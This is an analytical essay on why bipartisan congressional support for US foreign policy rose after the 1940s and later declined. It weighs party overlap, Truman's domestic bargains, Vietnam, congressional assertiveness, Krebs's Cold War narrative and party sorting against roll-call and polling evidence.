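Before the 1940s, regional and party divisions reinforced each other. The Republican North wanted a strong military and tariffs against European goods, while the Democratic South wanted a small military and freer trade. Kupchan and Trubowitz argue that industrial growth changed this. Northeastern manufacturers came to depend on European customers, so they had a stake in a stable and prosperous Europe. The South still needed open markets for its raw materials, and it was gaining military bases. The Democratic Party was also winning more voters in the North, so both regions now had a large say in it.

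Republicans were less united. Their eastern wing accepted the new policy, but members from the Great Plains and the Mountain West worried about cheap imports of food and raw materials, and about paying for aid and defence that mostly benefited other regions. Republican presidents before Ronald Reagan therefore looked for cheaper versions of containment that relied more on allies. Growing prosperity also helped hold the agreement together by calming the class conflicts of the 1930s. By 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association was complaining that the parties were too much alike.

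Kupchan and Trubowitz measured the overlap between the parties by counting the members of Congress who were closer to the midpoint between the parties than to the centre of their own party. If the typical Democrat scores −0.4 on a left-right scale and the typical Republican +0.4, the midpoint is 0. A Democrat at −0.15 is 0.15 from the midpoint and 0.25 from the party's centre, and so counts as a moderate. By the 1950s, moderates made up a substantial part of Congress, so a president who lost the votes of one wing of his own party could hope to replace them with votes from the other party.

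Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* shows how much of this has disappeared. Its figures come from DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their roll-call votes.

| Measure | 1971–72 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| House Republicans less conservative than the most conservative Democrat | 144 | 0 |
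| House Democrats less liberal than the most liberal Republican | 52 | 0 |
| Moderates in both chambers | More than 160 | About two dozen |
| Average House Democrat | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Average House Republican | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Southern share of House Democrats | 31% | 22% |
| Southern share of House Republicans | Under 15% | About 42% |

The first two rows are the most striking but the least reliable, because a single unusually conservative Democrat can add dozens of Republicans to the count. The party averages are more reliable, and the distance between them grew from 0.56 to 0.89, mostly because Republicans moved right. The parties stopped overlapping in the House after 2002 and in the Senate in 2004.

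The parties have not moved back together since. Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) found them further apart than at any time in the last 80 years, a period that includes the whole Cold War. Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the share of partisan votes in Congress in 2025 was more than ten percentage points above the previous record of 74.6 per cent, set in 2023.

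#### How overlap worked in the Senate of 1949–50

In *Economic Interests, Party, and Ideology*, the political scientist Benjamin Fordham (1998) studied how region and party affected foreign policy votes in the early Cold War. He used 92 Senate roll calls from 1949 and 1950 to score each senator from −1, for always opposing the Truman administration, to 1, for always supporting it. Only sixteen Republicans scored above zero, and ten of them were from the Northeast.

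Fordham then compared the scores with the economies of the senators' states. Senators from states whose industries competed with imports tended to oppose Truman's policy. Senators tended to support it where local banks lent heavily to Europe and to oppose it where they lent heavily to Asia, as one would expect of a policy that put Europe first. The banks' influence was stronger on Republicans than on Democrats. Most of these patterns held when he looked only at votes on NATO, military aid and military spending, where concern about security should have been strongest.

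The bank result needs some caution. American lending to Asia totalled $108 million in 1950, about 0.2 per cent of the loans in Fordham's data. He suggests that bankers were thinking of future business, which is possible, but lending may also reflect a region's other ties to the rest of the world.

Party mattered more than any of these factors. Other things being equal, a Democrat scored about one point higher than a Republican on Fordham's two-point scale. So even in 1949 and 1950 the parties were far apart across all the votes, many of which were on attempts to cut or limit a programme rather than on final passage. A minority of Republicans, concentrated in one region, supplied much of the support that made the policy bipartisan. Southern Democrats supported Truman more than Republicans did but less than other Democrats, which suggests that the alliance between North and South was weaker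 than Kupchan and Trubowitz's account implies.

There are still good reasons to treat overlap between the parties as the main explanation. It explains why cooperation was possible on so many different votes over more than twenty years, and it fits Myrick's finding that domestic polarization predicts reactions to crises better than the crises themselves do. The main statistical weakness is that the DW-NOMINATE scores used to measure overlap come from roll-call votes, so using them to explain other roll-call votes is partly circular.

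But overlap was not enough to hold the agreement together. The parties still overlapped a great deal in 1971 and 1972, when the Vietnam War had already broken much of the agreement. Overlap isn't necessary for every vote either, since Congress passed sanctions on Russia almost unanimously in 2017, long after the overlap had vanished. Overlap should also have helped domestic bills as much as foreign policy ones, so something else must explain the gap between three in four votes on foreign policy and one in two on domestic bills.

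### Material bargains

Fordham thinks Truman won support for his foreign policy partly by making concessions on domestic policy. His main case is the rearmament of 1950. On 7 April that year, State and Defense Department officials sent Truman a paper known as NSC-68. NSC-68 argued that the Soviet Union was making an all-out effort to extend its control over the world and that the United States and its allies needed a rapid military build-up. According to Fordham's *Building the Cold War Consensus*, the US military budget more than tripled in 1950.

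Historians usually explain NSC-68 as a response to two shocks in autumn 1949, the news of the Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China. Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, objects that the dates don't fit. In the summer of 1949, Truman's budget director, Frank Pace, had proposed cutting the next military budget from $15 billion to $13 billion. Truman announced the Soviet test in September and went ahead with the cuts a week later. The budget he sent to Congress in January 1950 contained nearly all of them.

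In Fordham's account, the president's advisers changed over the next few months. Edwin Nourse, the chief economic adviser, thought large deficits were as dangerous as military weakness. He resigned, and his successor, Leon Keyserling, believed the economy could carry much more military spending. Paul Nitze, who also wanted more, replaced George Kennan as head of planning at the State Department. Pace went to run the Army after the State Department suggested the move. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary and another opponent of higher spending, returned from a trip to Europe to find that his military chiefs had already approved the paper.

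Truman still had to get the money from Congress, where most members wanted further cuts. Fordham used the papers of a White House aide, Stephen Spingarn, to identify what Truman probably gave up in return. In November 1949 Spingarn's list of the most important bills included national health insurance, new farm subsidies and the repeal of the Taft-Hartley Act, a law that restricted trade unions. By the end of May 1950 all three were off the list. NSC-68 had itself recommended putting off some domestic programmes to make room for rearmament.

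In his book, Fordham writes that the administration made another concession by going along with conservative demands for a campaign against radicals in the unions and elsewhere. Businesses with interests abroad got the foreign policy they wanted. Businesses that sold mainly at home and worried about organized labour got domestic policies they liked, without which they would have opposed such an expensive foreign policy.

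The two lists are good evidence that Truman's priorities changed, but not that any senator voted for rearmament because of that change. Congress had made no progress on the three proposals by then, so the White House may have just given up on them. Some of the supposed beneficiaries also kept opposing Truman's policies. Taft had every reason to welcome the end of the national health insurance proposal, yet in 1951 he led the opposition to sending more troops to Europe.

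The Korean War is the main rival explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes NSC-68 as a paper that seemed bound for obscurity until the war revived it. Fordham, however, argues that Truman had decided on rearmament before the North Korean invasion of 25 June. The president's staff were already planning a major speech on the programme, and on 16 June Averell Harriman started work as a special assistant whose duties included coordinating it. This evidence is fairly convincing about Truman but much less so about Congress, and Fordham himself accepts that nobody can know whether Congress would have funded rearmament without the war.

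#### Defence spending in members' districts

The spending itself also created a less deliberate kind of bargain. When a factory or base employs thousands of people in a district, the district's representative has a reason to protect the defence budget, whichever party is in power. Thorpe (2016) notes in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* that military suppliers operate in all 50 states and most counties, although the South, the West and places outside cities get more than their share of the contracts.

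Researchers have had trouble finding an effect of local military spending on congressional votes. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* describes early studies in which senators from states with a large military industry were only slightly more hawkish than others, and party and ideology seemed likely to matter more. Fordham (2008), in *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues*, reports that most later research also puts ideology first, but he thinks this research defines economic interest too narrowly because it counts a state's military contracts and ignores its stake in the trade and investment that security policy was meant to protect.

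Thorpe's book *The American Warfare State* explains the weak results differently. A contract matters more to a district with few industries than to one with many, so averaging over all districts hides a strong effect in the places that depend on military work. This sensible correction makes local spending a good explanation for why defence budgets are so hard to cut.

Military spending is a poor explanation for how the agreement began, because Congress approved the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty while the military budget was still small by later standards. The spending also did not keep either party's position constant, even though budgets stayed large from the 1950s to the 1980s. Thorpe writes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s, but that the parties had switched places by the 1980s, as the South became Republican and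 the Democrats' strongholds in the Northeast and Midwest lost defence work.

### Presidents who shared decisions and credit

A party that has helped make a decision finds it harder to attack the result, and it can claim some of the credit if the decision succeeds. Franklin Roosevelt learned this from Woodrow Wilson's failure to get the United States into the League of Nations. According to Kupchan and Trubowitz, Wilson had designed his plans for Democratic supporters and ignored what Republicans wanted. Roosevelt gave Republicans important foreign policy posts and worked closely with Wendell Willkie, the Republican he had beaten in the 1940 election. He also kept provisions that might provoke Republicans out of the United Nations Charter, which the Senate approved in 1945 with only two votes against.

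The contrast is useful because both presidents needed two-thirds of the Senate and so had the same reason to consult senators. It can't settle whether consultation made the difference, because the Second World War had changed many minds in between.

The Truman administration was selective about which Republicans it worked with. In a 1994 radio interview that Fordham quotes, Nitze recalled that the administration had decided to build up Vandenberg against Taft, "create a split within the Republican Party" and use the split to pass its policy, and he said the plan worked. Nitze was speaking more than forty years later and may have made the plan sound neater than it was, but his account is consistent with the Republican splits in the roll calls of 1948 and 1949.

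In 1950 the administration tried to repeat this without Vandenberg, who was at home with cancer. Truman brought John Foster Dulles into the State Department as a consultant in April. He also agreed with Styles Bridges, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, to consult regularly with five leading Republicans, including Taft and Wherry. But Connally objected that the consultations would bypass his Foreign Relations Committee, and Truman dropped the plan for them.

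The State Department also tried informal evening gatherings, but many conservative Republicans stayed away. Fordham suggests that they did not want to be seen socializing with officials of a department they were accusing of harbouring communists. Taft prepared a statement for one of these evenings saying that appointing Republicans to office could not make a policy bipartisan.

Consulting Vandenberg had worked because he wanted to be consulted and because enough Republicans, many from the Northeast, had their own reasons to follow him. Taft's wing had no such reasons, even after Dulles's appointment.

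## When and why did the agreement decline?

The voting record shows a large decline but no single break, although the usual explanation is that the Vietnam War ended the agreement. Friedman uses the term "erosion thesis" for the wider view that Democrats and Republicans have steadily lost common ground on foreign policy. In the House, bipartisan support for the president had already fallen under John Kennedy, before American combat units went to Vietnam. In the Senate, it held up under Lyndon Johnson and was about thirty percentage points lower by the 1980s.

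The Vietnam War probably explains much of the later decline in agreement. Party sorting, in which liberals gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican Party, better explains why agreement did not recover after the war.

### Counting the votes

Two studies of the years 1947 to 1988 reach different conclusions about Vietnam. They are *Bipartisanship, Partisanship, and Ideology in Congressional-Executive Foreign Policy Relations, 1947-1988* (Wittkopf and McCormick, 1990) and *Presidential Support in Congress* (Meernik, 1993). Both used roll-call votes on which the president had taken a position and counted a vote as bipartisan if a majority of each party supported that position.

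The score measures what Tama's typology calls classic bipartisanship, in which both parties support the president. This is narrower than basic bipartisanship, in which the parties only have to agree with each other. If both parties vote overwhelmingly against something the president wants, the vote counts as a failure of bipartisanship. A falling score can therefore mean that the parties disagreed with each other more often or that both opposed the president more often.

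Meernik's percentages for three presidents show how different the two chambers were.

| President | House votes with majorities of both parties behind the president | Senate votes with majorities of both parties behind the president |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower | 68.3% | 72.2% |
| Johnson | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| Reagan | 24.7% | 42.1% |

Some of the vote counts printed in Meernik's Senate table repeat other rows, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts.

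The House figure fell by 25 points between Eisenhower and Johnson and by another 19 between Johnson and Reagan, so more than half of the fall had happened by the time Johnson left office. The Senate figure barely moved between Eisenhower and Johnson, then fell by 30 points.

Eisenhower and Reagan make the fairest comparison, because both were Republicans who faced a Democratic House for most or all of their time in office. The House figure under Reagan was little more than a third of Eisenhower's, so the long decline can't just reflect which party held the White House. The drop under Kennedy and Johnson might partly reflect the change of party, because Republicans who had put up with foreign aid when Eisenhower asked for it had less reason to do so for a Democrat.

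#### Why the two studies disagree about Vietnam

Wittkopf and McCormick concluded that nobody could show that Vietnam was a major turning point, but Meernik found that the war had a large effect. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the result depends heavily on what a researcher compares the later votes with.

Much of the disagreement over Vietnam's role probably comes from the choice of comparison. Comparing the average score before the war with the average after it shows a big drop in both chambers, which makes Vietnam look like the cause. Checking whether the score fell more sharply at Vietnam than at other times makes the war look like one stage of a longer decline, because the House score was already falling under Kennedy. Neither comparison is wrong, but the first is a better test of whether things were different after the war, while the second better tests whether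 the war was the turning point.

Wittkopf and McCormick also found partisan and ideological conflict over foreign policy throughout the period. In their view, bipartisanship was strongest in the first two postwar decades and partly hid this conflict, which became easier to see when bipartisanship weakened. Consistent with this, Fordham found that party was already the best predictor of how senators voted on Truman's foreign policy in 1949 and 1950.

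A change in House procedure makes the later figures harder to interpret. Before 1971, members settled most amendments on the House floor without recording who voted which way. From 1971 a small group could demand a recorded vote, and from 1973 electronic voting made these votes quick. Votes on amendments tend to divide the parties more than votes on final passage, so the House score could have fallen somewhat even if nobody's opinions had changed. But the new procedure can't explain the earlier fall under Kennedy and Johnson, or any of the fall in the Senate.

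### The War Powers Resolution, 1973

By 1973 the United States was pulling out of Vietnam, and many members of Congress resented how Johnson and Richard Nixon had fought the war, especially Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. In June, Congress attached a ban on further combat in Indochina to a government funding bill, which the Senate passed 73 to 16.

The War Powers Resolution went further because it also applied to future wars. It required the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into combat and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approved. A Democrat, Clement Zablocki, introduced it in the House, but Fascinating Politics credits a Republican, Paul Findley of Illinois, with most of the drafting. Its main author in the Senate, Jacob Javits of New York, was also a Republican. John Stennis, the conservative Mississippi Democrat who chaired the Armed Services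 Committee, supported it because he did not want the country to slip gradually into another war without "the moral support and sanction of the American people".

Some of the strongest objections came from the left. Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat who had wanted a tough law, thought the final text let presidents start wars without restraint. He called it "a menace", according to the encyclopedia entry *War Powers Resolution (1973)*. Bella Abzug, one of the most left-wing members of the House, argued that the resolution gave the president a power he did not already have. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, feared instead that it would make it harder for Nixon to turn a ceasefire into a lasting peace.

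Nixon vetoed the resolution on 24 October. Four days earlier, his order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor had led to the departure of the two top Justice Department officials. Supporters already had more than two-thirds of the Senate but not of the House, so the Democratic Speaker and the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action lobbied eleven members who had voted no. Eight of them switched, including Abzug. On 7 November the House overrode the veto by 284 to 135, four votes more than needed.

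Watergate had badly damaged Nixon by then, but the party totals suggest that House Republicans did not desert him. They voted 73 to 109 on the resolution in July (40 per cent in favour), 75 to 84 on the final text in October, before the firing (47 per cent), and 87 to 103 on the override, after it (46 per cent). The override passed because Democratic support rose from 81 to 86 per cent and nearly sixty more members voted than in October.

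The Senate voted to override the veto later the same day, by 75 to 18, with Republicans 25 to 14 in favour and Democrats 50 to 3. The override vote was therefore partisan in the House but showed anti-presidential bipartisanship in the Senate. Neither vote counts as bipartisan on Meernik's measure. The Senate margin needs a little caution, because the House had already voted to override and senators knew how their own vote would turn out. Six of them switched sides from their earlier vote, four to support the override and two to oppose it.

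The coalition also included some very conservative Republicans. H. R. Gross of Iowa, who disliked almost all government spending, voted to override the veto. So did John Rousselot of California, the only member of Congress in the far-right John Birch Society. Much of the Republican suspicion of foreign wars had faded since Taft, but these members still voted with liberal Democrats to limit a president of their own party.

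In *White House Statement About House Action Overriding the War Powers Resolution Veto* (1973), the Nixon White House said the override damaged the country's ability to deter its enemies. It warned that allies would lose confidence in American help and that adversaries might be encouraged to make trouble.

### Détente and SALT II

Nixon's policy of détente, which aimed to relax tension with the Soviet Union through negotiation and trade, began with wide support. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A companion agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years, met more resistance. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, objected that it left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. He persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty give the two sides equal numbers, and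 later attacked détente through limits on Soviet trade.

Conservative Republicans also disliked détente. Ronald Reagan made it a main target when he challenged President Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976. The quarrel split both parties. Jackson and Reagan thought Nixon and Ford were too soft on the Soviet Union, while other Democrats thought the arms race was the bigger danger.

Jimmy Carter, the Democrat who beat Ford, signed the second arms treaty, SALT II, with Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979. In November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only 9 to 6, with both parties divided. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the full Senate never voted on it.

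One of the most important foreign policy disputes of the decade therefore barely appears in a count of Senate roll calls. If the treaty had come to a vote and failed, Carter's score for bipartisan support would have been lower, so a measure based on these votes probably understates the conflict here.

SALT II went unratified and remained in dispute for years, and by 1987 the main division was between the parties. That year House Democrats put a requirement that the administration obey the treaty into a $9 billion spending bill, along with a ban on almost all nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also stopped testing. Republican leaders objected to both. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a motion to kill the bill failed by 151 to 261, with most Republicans backing it.

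### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s a mass campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Reagan opposed it because he thought a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and he wanted to build up American forces before negotiating.

In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a Reagan-backed alternative to the freeze. After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, with most Democrats in favour and most Republicans against. The Republican Senate rejected a similar proposal by 58 to 40 that October.

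The House freeze resolution did not bind the president, and its supporters had accepted amendments that weakened it. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Some Democrats voted for both, which is a reason to doubt how deep the division over the freeze went. By doing so, a member could support a popular movement without looking weak on defence.

### Aid to the Nicaraguan contras

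The votes on aid to Nicaragua's contra rebels show the decline much more clearly. The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, had taken power in Nicaragua in 1979, and in December 1981 Reagan secretly authorized support for the contras. A chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Votes Contra Aid, Supporting Bush Strategy* lists $19 million in covert military aid in 1981 and the same amount in 1982, when Congress barred using the money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. Congress voted another $24 million in 1983. The next year, members learned that the CIA had overseen the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, and Congress cut off the aid.

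In April 1985 Reagan asked Congress for $14 million for the Contras. An hour before the Senate vote, he promised to reopen talks with the Nicaraguan government and to spend the money only on supplies such as food and medicine. He won in the Senate by 53 to 46, but the House rejected the request by 248 to 180, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves but House Rejects Funds for Contras* (1985). Partisanship had some influence on the result. Two Democratic senators, Tom Harkin and John Kerry, had just returned from Nicaragua with a peace offer from the Sandinistas, and Republican leaders said anger at the trip had pushed some wavering Republicans towards Reagan.

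In 1986 Reagan asked for $100 million for the Contras, most of it for weapons. The House rejected the request in March by 222 to 210, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Rejects Reagan Plea for Contras Aid, 222 to 210*. In June it approved the same sum by 221 to 209. The June version released the money in three stages, delayed heavy weapons until the following February, and added $300 million in economic aid for four neighbouring countries. Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, said the changes let members who switched their votes tell people at home "I voted on something different", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Arms Aid for Contras, 221-209*.

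| Roll call | Result | Republicans with the president | Democrats with the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| War powers override, House, 1973 | Passed 284–135 | 103 of 190 (54%) | 32 of 229 (14%) |
| War powers override, Senate, 1973 | Passed 75–18 | 14 of 39 (36%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
| Contra aid, Senate, April 1985 | Passed 53–46 | 43 of 52 (83%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| Contra aid, House, March 1986 | Failed 210–222 | 164 of 180 (91%) | 46 of 252 (18%) |
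| Contra aid, House, June 1986 | Passed 221–209 | 170 of 181 (94%) | 51 of 249 (20%) |

Reagan called the June vote "a step forward in bipartisan consensus" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), though only one in five Democrats had supported him. In 1948 and 1949, around three-quarters of the opposition party had supported Truman in the House vote on the Marshall Plan and in the vote on the North Atlantic Treaty.

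With the parties so divided, a handful of members decided the policy. Reagan gained only eleven votes in the House between March and June, six from Republicans and five from Democrats. A White House legal memo in the Reagan Library shows how often the rules changed as a result. From October 1984 intelligence agencies could not spend money supporting the contras. In August 1985 the State Department began distributing $27 million in humanitarian aid, and in December Congress allowed $13 million for "communication" and "advice". The $100 million programme, which included weapons, began in October 1986. In February 1988 the House rejected a further $36.25 million by 219 to 211.

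The totals from one vote on contra aid are badly misleading on their own. In spring 1986 House Democrats proposed a complete ban on new money for the contras, expecting it to fail, and planned to offer Reagan a small part of his request afterwards. Republicans waited until the last moment, then nearly all voted for the ban. It passed by 361 to 66, spoiling the Democrats' plan. Time described Republicans standing in the chamber, applauding and laughing. By the basic test this was an overwhelming bipartisan vote against contra aid, but most of the Republicans who voted for the ban wanted the contras to have the money.

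Contra aid may not have been part of the original agreement. Containment did not include overthrowing Soviet power where it already ruled, and the contras were fighting a government already in place. Friedman argues that most Americans in Truman's and Eisenhower's time also disapproved of sending American forces to topple foreign governments. The comparison is imperfect because Reagan sent money and weapons instead of troops. But a Democrat who had supported containment in 1949 could have opposed contra aid in 1986 without changing his views.

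### Which explanation fits the dates?

#### Vietnam

The Vietnam War fits the timing of the decline in bipartisan support fairly well in the Senate but only partly in the House. If the war caused the decline, support should have held steady until about 1965, when Johnson sent combat troops, and then fallen in both chambers. In the House, it had already begun to fall under Kennedy.

Even the Senate record doesn't quite fit this account. American troops were fighting in Vietnam for most of Johnson's presidency, and the war was very unpopular by the end of it, yet majorities of both parties in the Senate still backed him on 72 per cent of votes. This is probably because the war divided Democrats from each other before it divided them from Republicans. Meernik's measure counts whether a majority of each party backed the president, so it doesn't change if a third of Democratic senators turn against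 a Democratic president. It starts to fall only when his opponents approach half of the party. Many Democrats also found it easier to oppose the war once Nixon was in charge of it.

Opponents of later policies drew on Vietnam for their arguments. In 1985 House Democrats called Reagan's request for contra aid a Gulf of Tonkin resolution for Central America, comparing it to the 1964 vote that had opened the way to the Vietnam War. Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker, was convinced that Nicaragua would become another unwinnable war. These comparisons alone don't show that Vietnam caused the opposition, since people often pick historical examples that suit the position they already hold. But O'Neill kept using his control of the House to block Reagan while other Democrats wanted a compromise, which suggests that his fear of another Vietnam was sincere.

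In *The Cold War Consensus*, Wittkopf and McCormick (1990) examined polls on attitudes to communism, the use of American troops abroad and relations with the Soviet Union. They found some change in public opinion after Vietnam, but in some respects it was less dramatic than the usual story implies. Elected politicians may therefore have moved apart faster than their voters did.

#### A more assertive Congress

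Another explanation is that Congress stopped deferring to presidents. This would have produced a break around 1973, and both parties should have opposed the president on many of the new votes.

The Senate's override of Nixon's veto is a good example. Nixon had worked to win the support of Southern Democrats, but only one of them, Sam Ervin of North Carolina, voted to sustain the veto, because he thought the resolution was unconstitutional. The House is a weaker example, since most Republicans there sided with Nixon. The explanation fits the 1980s badly. Congress was assertive about Nicaragua, but nearly all of the resistance came from Democrats, and most Republicans backed Reagan. After the Senate approved contra aid in 1985, Richard Lugar, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said that "the President is still in charge of foreign policy".

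The effect of a more assertive Congress is also hard to separate from that of the Vietnam War. Members gave the war as their main reason for wanting their powers back, so the war may have weakened bipartisan agreement partly by making Congress more assertive.

#### Krebs and the Cold War narrative

The political scientist Ronald Krebs thinks the usual dates are wrong. In *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall* (2015), he traced what he calls the Cold War narrative, the shared story in which an aggressive communist bloc threatened the United States everywhere and a loss in one country endangered others. He used nearly 9,100 editorials published from 1945 to 1991 in the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, which he chose because they stood at opposite ends of the political spectrum. He treated an idea as dominant when both papers took it for granted.

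His assistants collected editorials from every fifth day, or every third day when a paper had published too few. Coders then answered a 14-point questionnaire about each one. They recorded, for example, whether it portrayed the communist world as a single bloc, whether it treated the threat as real or exaggerated, and whether it said the United States should worry about other countries turning communist.

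Krebs found that the shared story was narrower than historians had thought. It became dominant only in the 1950s, during and after the Korean War, and was breaking down in the early 1960s, before Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam. Contrary to the common idea that failure discredits a policy, he argues that when a war is going badly, critics find it safer to accept the government's general view of the world and attack how it has applied that view. In Korea, conservative Republicans blamed Truman for not pursuing containment consistently enough in Asia, which strengthened the case for containing communism everywhere. Success gives politicians more room to question the story. For Krebs, the decisive success was the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba.

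The book chapter *Tracing the Cold War consensus* (Krebs, 2015) argues that Vietnam did less to change the Cold War narrative than people assume. Most critics of the war, Krebs writes, called it too costly or a misuse of containment, and only the most extreme doves rejected the reasoning behind the Cold War itself. Republican hawks became the strongest supporters of an active policy against communism rather than returning to Taft's kind of nationalism.

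The early date is the most useful part of this argument, because none of the other explanations predicts a change before 1965. The House figures under Kennedy and Johnson fit the prediction, but only loosely, since Kennedy's figure includes almost two years of votes from before the missile crisis. The Senate also gave Johnson as much bipartisan support as it had given Eisenhower, even though the shared story had supposedly disappeared by then.

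The beginning of the period is a bigger problem for using Krebs's findings to explain votes. If the story became dominant only in the 1950s, Congress approved the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty before then. Politicians could evidently vote together without sharing a full account of the Cold War, so losing that account need not be why they later divided.

The editorials are good evidence of what two important newspapers thought, but weaker evidence about Congress. The coding was also fairly rough. Two coders gave the same answer 78 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, averaged 0.49 across the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors of that size should not create a trend over many years, but they make it risky to date a change to a single year.

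#### Party sorting

Sorting can turn a bipartisan policy into a partisan one even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a chamber has 100 members from each party, and 120 members support a policy while 80 oppose it. If 65 of the supporters belong to Party A and 55 to Party B, the vote is bipartisan. Over twenty years, voters replace many members, until 95 of the supporters belong to Party A and 25 to Party B. The policy still passes by 120 to 80, but the vote is now partisan because three-quarters of Party B opposes it.

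This explanation holds only if members vote according to ideology as well as party, and there is good evidence that they do. Bendix and Jeong (2022), in *Beyond party*, studied amendments from 1971 to 2016 that let Congress restrict the president's spending on defence programmes and foreign aid. Ideology was the most consistent factor in whether members proposed and supported such limits on security bills.

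A slow process like this should produce a gradual decline that continues after Vietnam, with most of the drop coming late. It therefore can't explain the fall in the House by the 1960s, when the parties still overlapped heavily. It much more easily explains the low scores under Reagan, years after the war had ended. If Vietnam alone had divided the parties, agreement would probably have recovered somewhat as the memory of the war faded.

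The years after 1988 are also consistent with sorting. McCormick, Wittkopf and Danna (1997), in *Politics and Bipartisanship at the Water's Edge*, found that bipartisan support was lower under George H. W. Bush and in Bill Clinton's first term than under earlier presidents. They attribute part of this to the end of the Cold War, which they think sped up a decline already under way. Myrick's objection applies here too, since the South was turning Republican at the same time. McCormick and colleagues also found that bipartisanship suffered under both divided and unified control of the presidency and Congress, because divided control sharpened ideological conflict and unified control sharpened conflict between the parties.

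Before the House voted on contra aid in February 1988, both sides were trying to win over 20 to 30 undecided moderates, most of them Southern Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House, in Crucial Vote, Rejects Aid to Contras*. The moderates did not want to give the contras more weapons, but they did not want to abandon them either, and Democratic leaders promised these members a vote on a smaller package without weapons. As the parties sorted and the South elected more Republicans over the following years, presidents of both parties had fewer such moderates to bargain with.

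## Did the policies outlast the agreement?

Most of the main policies outlasted the agreement. In 2026 the United States was still a member of NATO, and it spent far more on its military than it had under Eisenhower, after adjusting for inflation. Trade policy has held up much worse, especially since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

Scholars disagree about what the policies' survival means. Supporters of the erosion thesis think the policies are weaker than they look, because the parties no longer share the ideas behind them. Their critics think the parties still share most of those ideas and argue mainly about newer ones. The critics have the better case on keeping the alliances and a strong military, but the thesis's supporters have the better case on trade and how far to consult allies.

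### Did the political centre collapse?

Kupchan and Trubowitz argued in 2007 that bipartisan support for postwar foreign policy had eroded. They described that policy as a combination of power and partnership. The United States kept a large military and was willing to use it, but worked through allies and international institutions. In their view, Republicans still supported military power but had lost interest in partnership, while Democrats still supported partnership but had lost interest in military power.

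They pointed to a series of divided votes. In 1991 the Senate authorized the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by only 52 to 47, mostly along party lines. In the mid-1990s bipartisan voting on foreign policy fell to its lowest level since the Second World War. It rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the partisan divide had returned by 2003. In 2007 only 17 of 201 House Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing George W. Bush's decision to send more troops to Baghdad. Voters were just as divided. In a poll that August, 14 per cent of Republicans and more than 93 per cent of Democrats opposed the Iraq War.

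Chaudoin, Milner and Tingley argued in *The Center Still Holds* (2010) that much of the decline in bipartisanship came from a change in what the House voted on. They sorted House votes on foreign policy from 1953 to 2003 by type. About 80 per cent of votes on final passage were bipartisan throughout. Only 30 to 40 per cent of votes on amendments were bipartisan after 1970, and the House recorded many more of these votes once its rules changed in the early 1970s. The estimated chance that a procedural vote, such as a motion to extend debate, would be bipartisan did fall, from about 70 per cent in 1970 to 30 per cent in 2003.

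The overall share of votes that are bipartisan can fall because the mix of votes changes, even if no kind of vote becomes more partisan. If 80 per cent of votes on final passage and 35 per cent of votes on amendments are bipartisan, then 60 final votes and 40 amendment votes give an overall rate of 62 per cent. With 30 final votes and 70 amendment votes, the rate is about 49 per cent.

This is a good reason to distrust a graph that lumps all votes together, but not to ignore procedural votes, which often decide which proposals members get to vote on.

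Chaudoin and colleagues had three other kinds of evidence, all of them weaker:

- **Polls.** From 1945 to 2006, surveys repeatedly asked whether the United States should take an active part in world affairs, and the parties' answers differed little. This suggests that neither party's voters had turned isolationist. But a Republican who wanted to invade Iraq and a Democrat who wanted to work through the United Nations could both say yes, so the question can't detect a split between power and partnership.
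- **Cosponsors.** On a scale where 0 means that a bill's sponsors came equally from both parties and 1 means they all came from one, foreign policy bills averaged 0.49 between 1973 and 2003, with no clear trend. The average for all bills was 0.53, and that was steady too. Since Congress was becoming much more partisan on domestic policy in those years, the measure probably isn't sensitive enough to detect polarization.
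- **Gridlock.** Congress failed to act on important foreign policy issues no more often after the Vietnam War or the Cold War than before. But one party can sometimes pass a law without much help from the other.

They did find a flaw in the earlier polling evidence. Kupchan and Trubowitz had compared answers to different questions, about the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1968 and about defence spending from 1994 to 2004. Even on those figures, the parties' voters were about as far apart in 1952 and 1964 as in 2000 and 2002.

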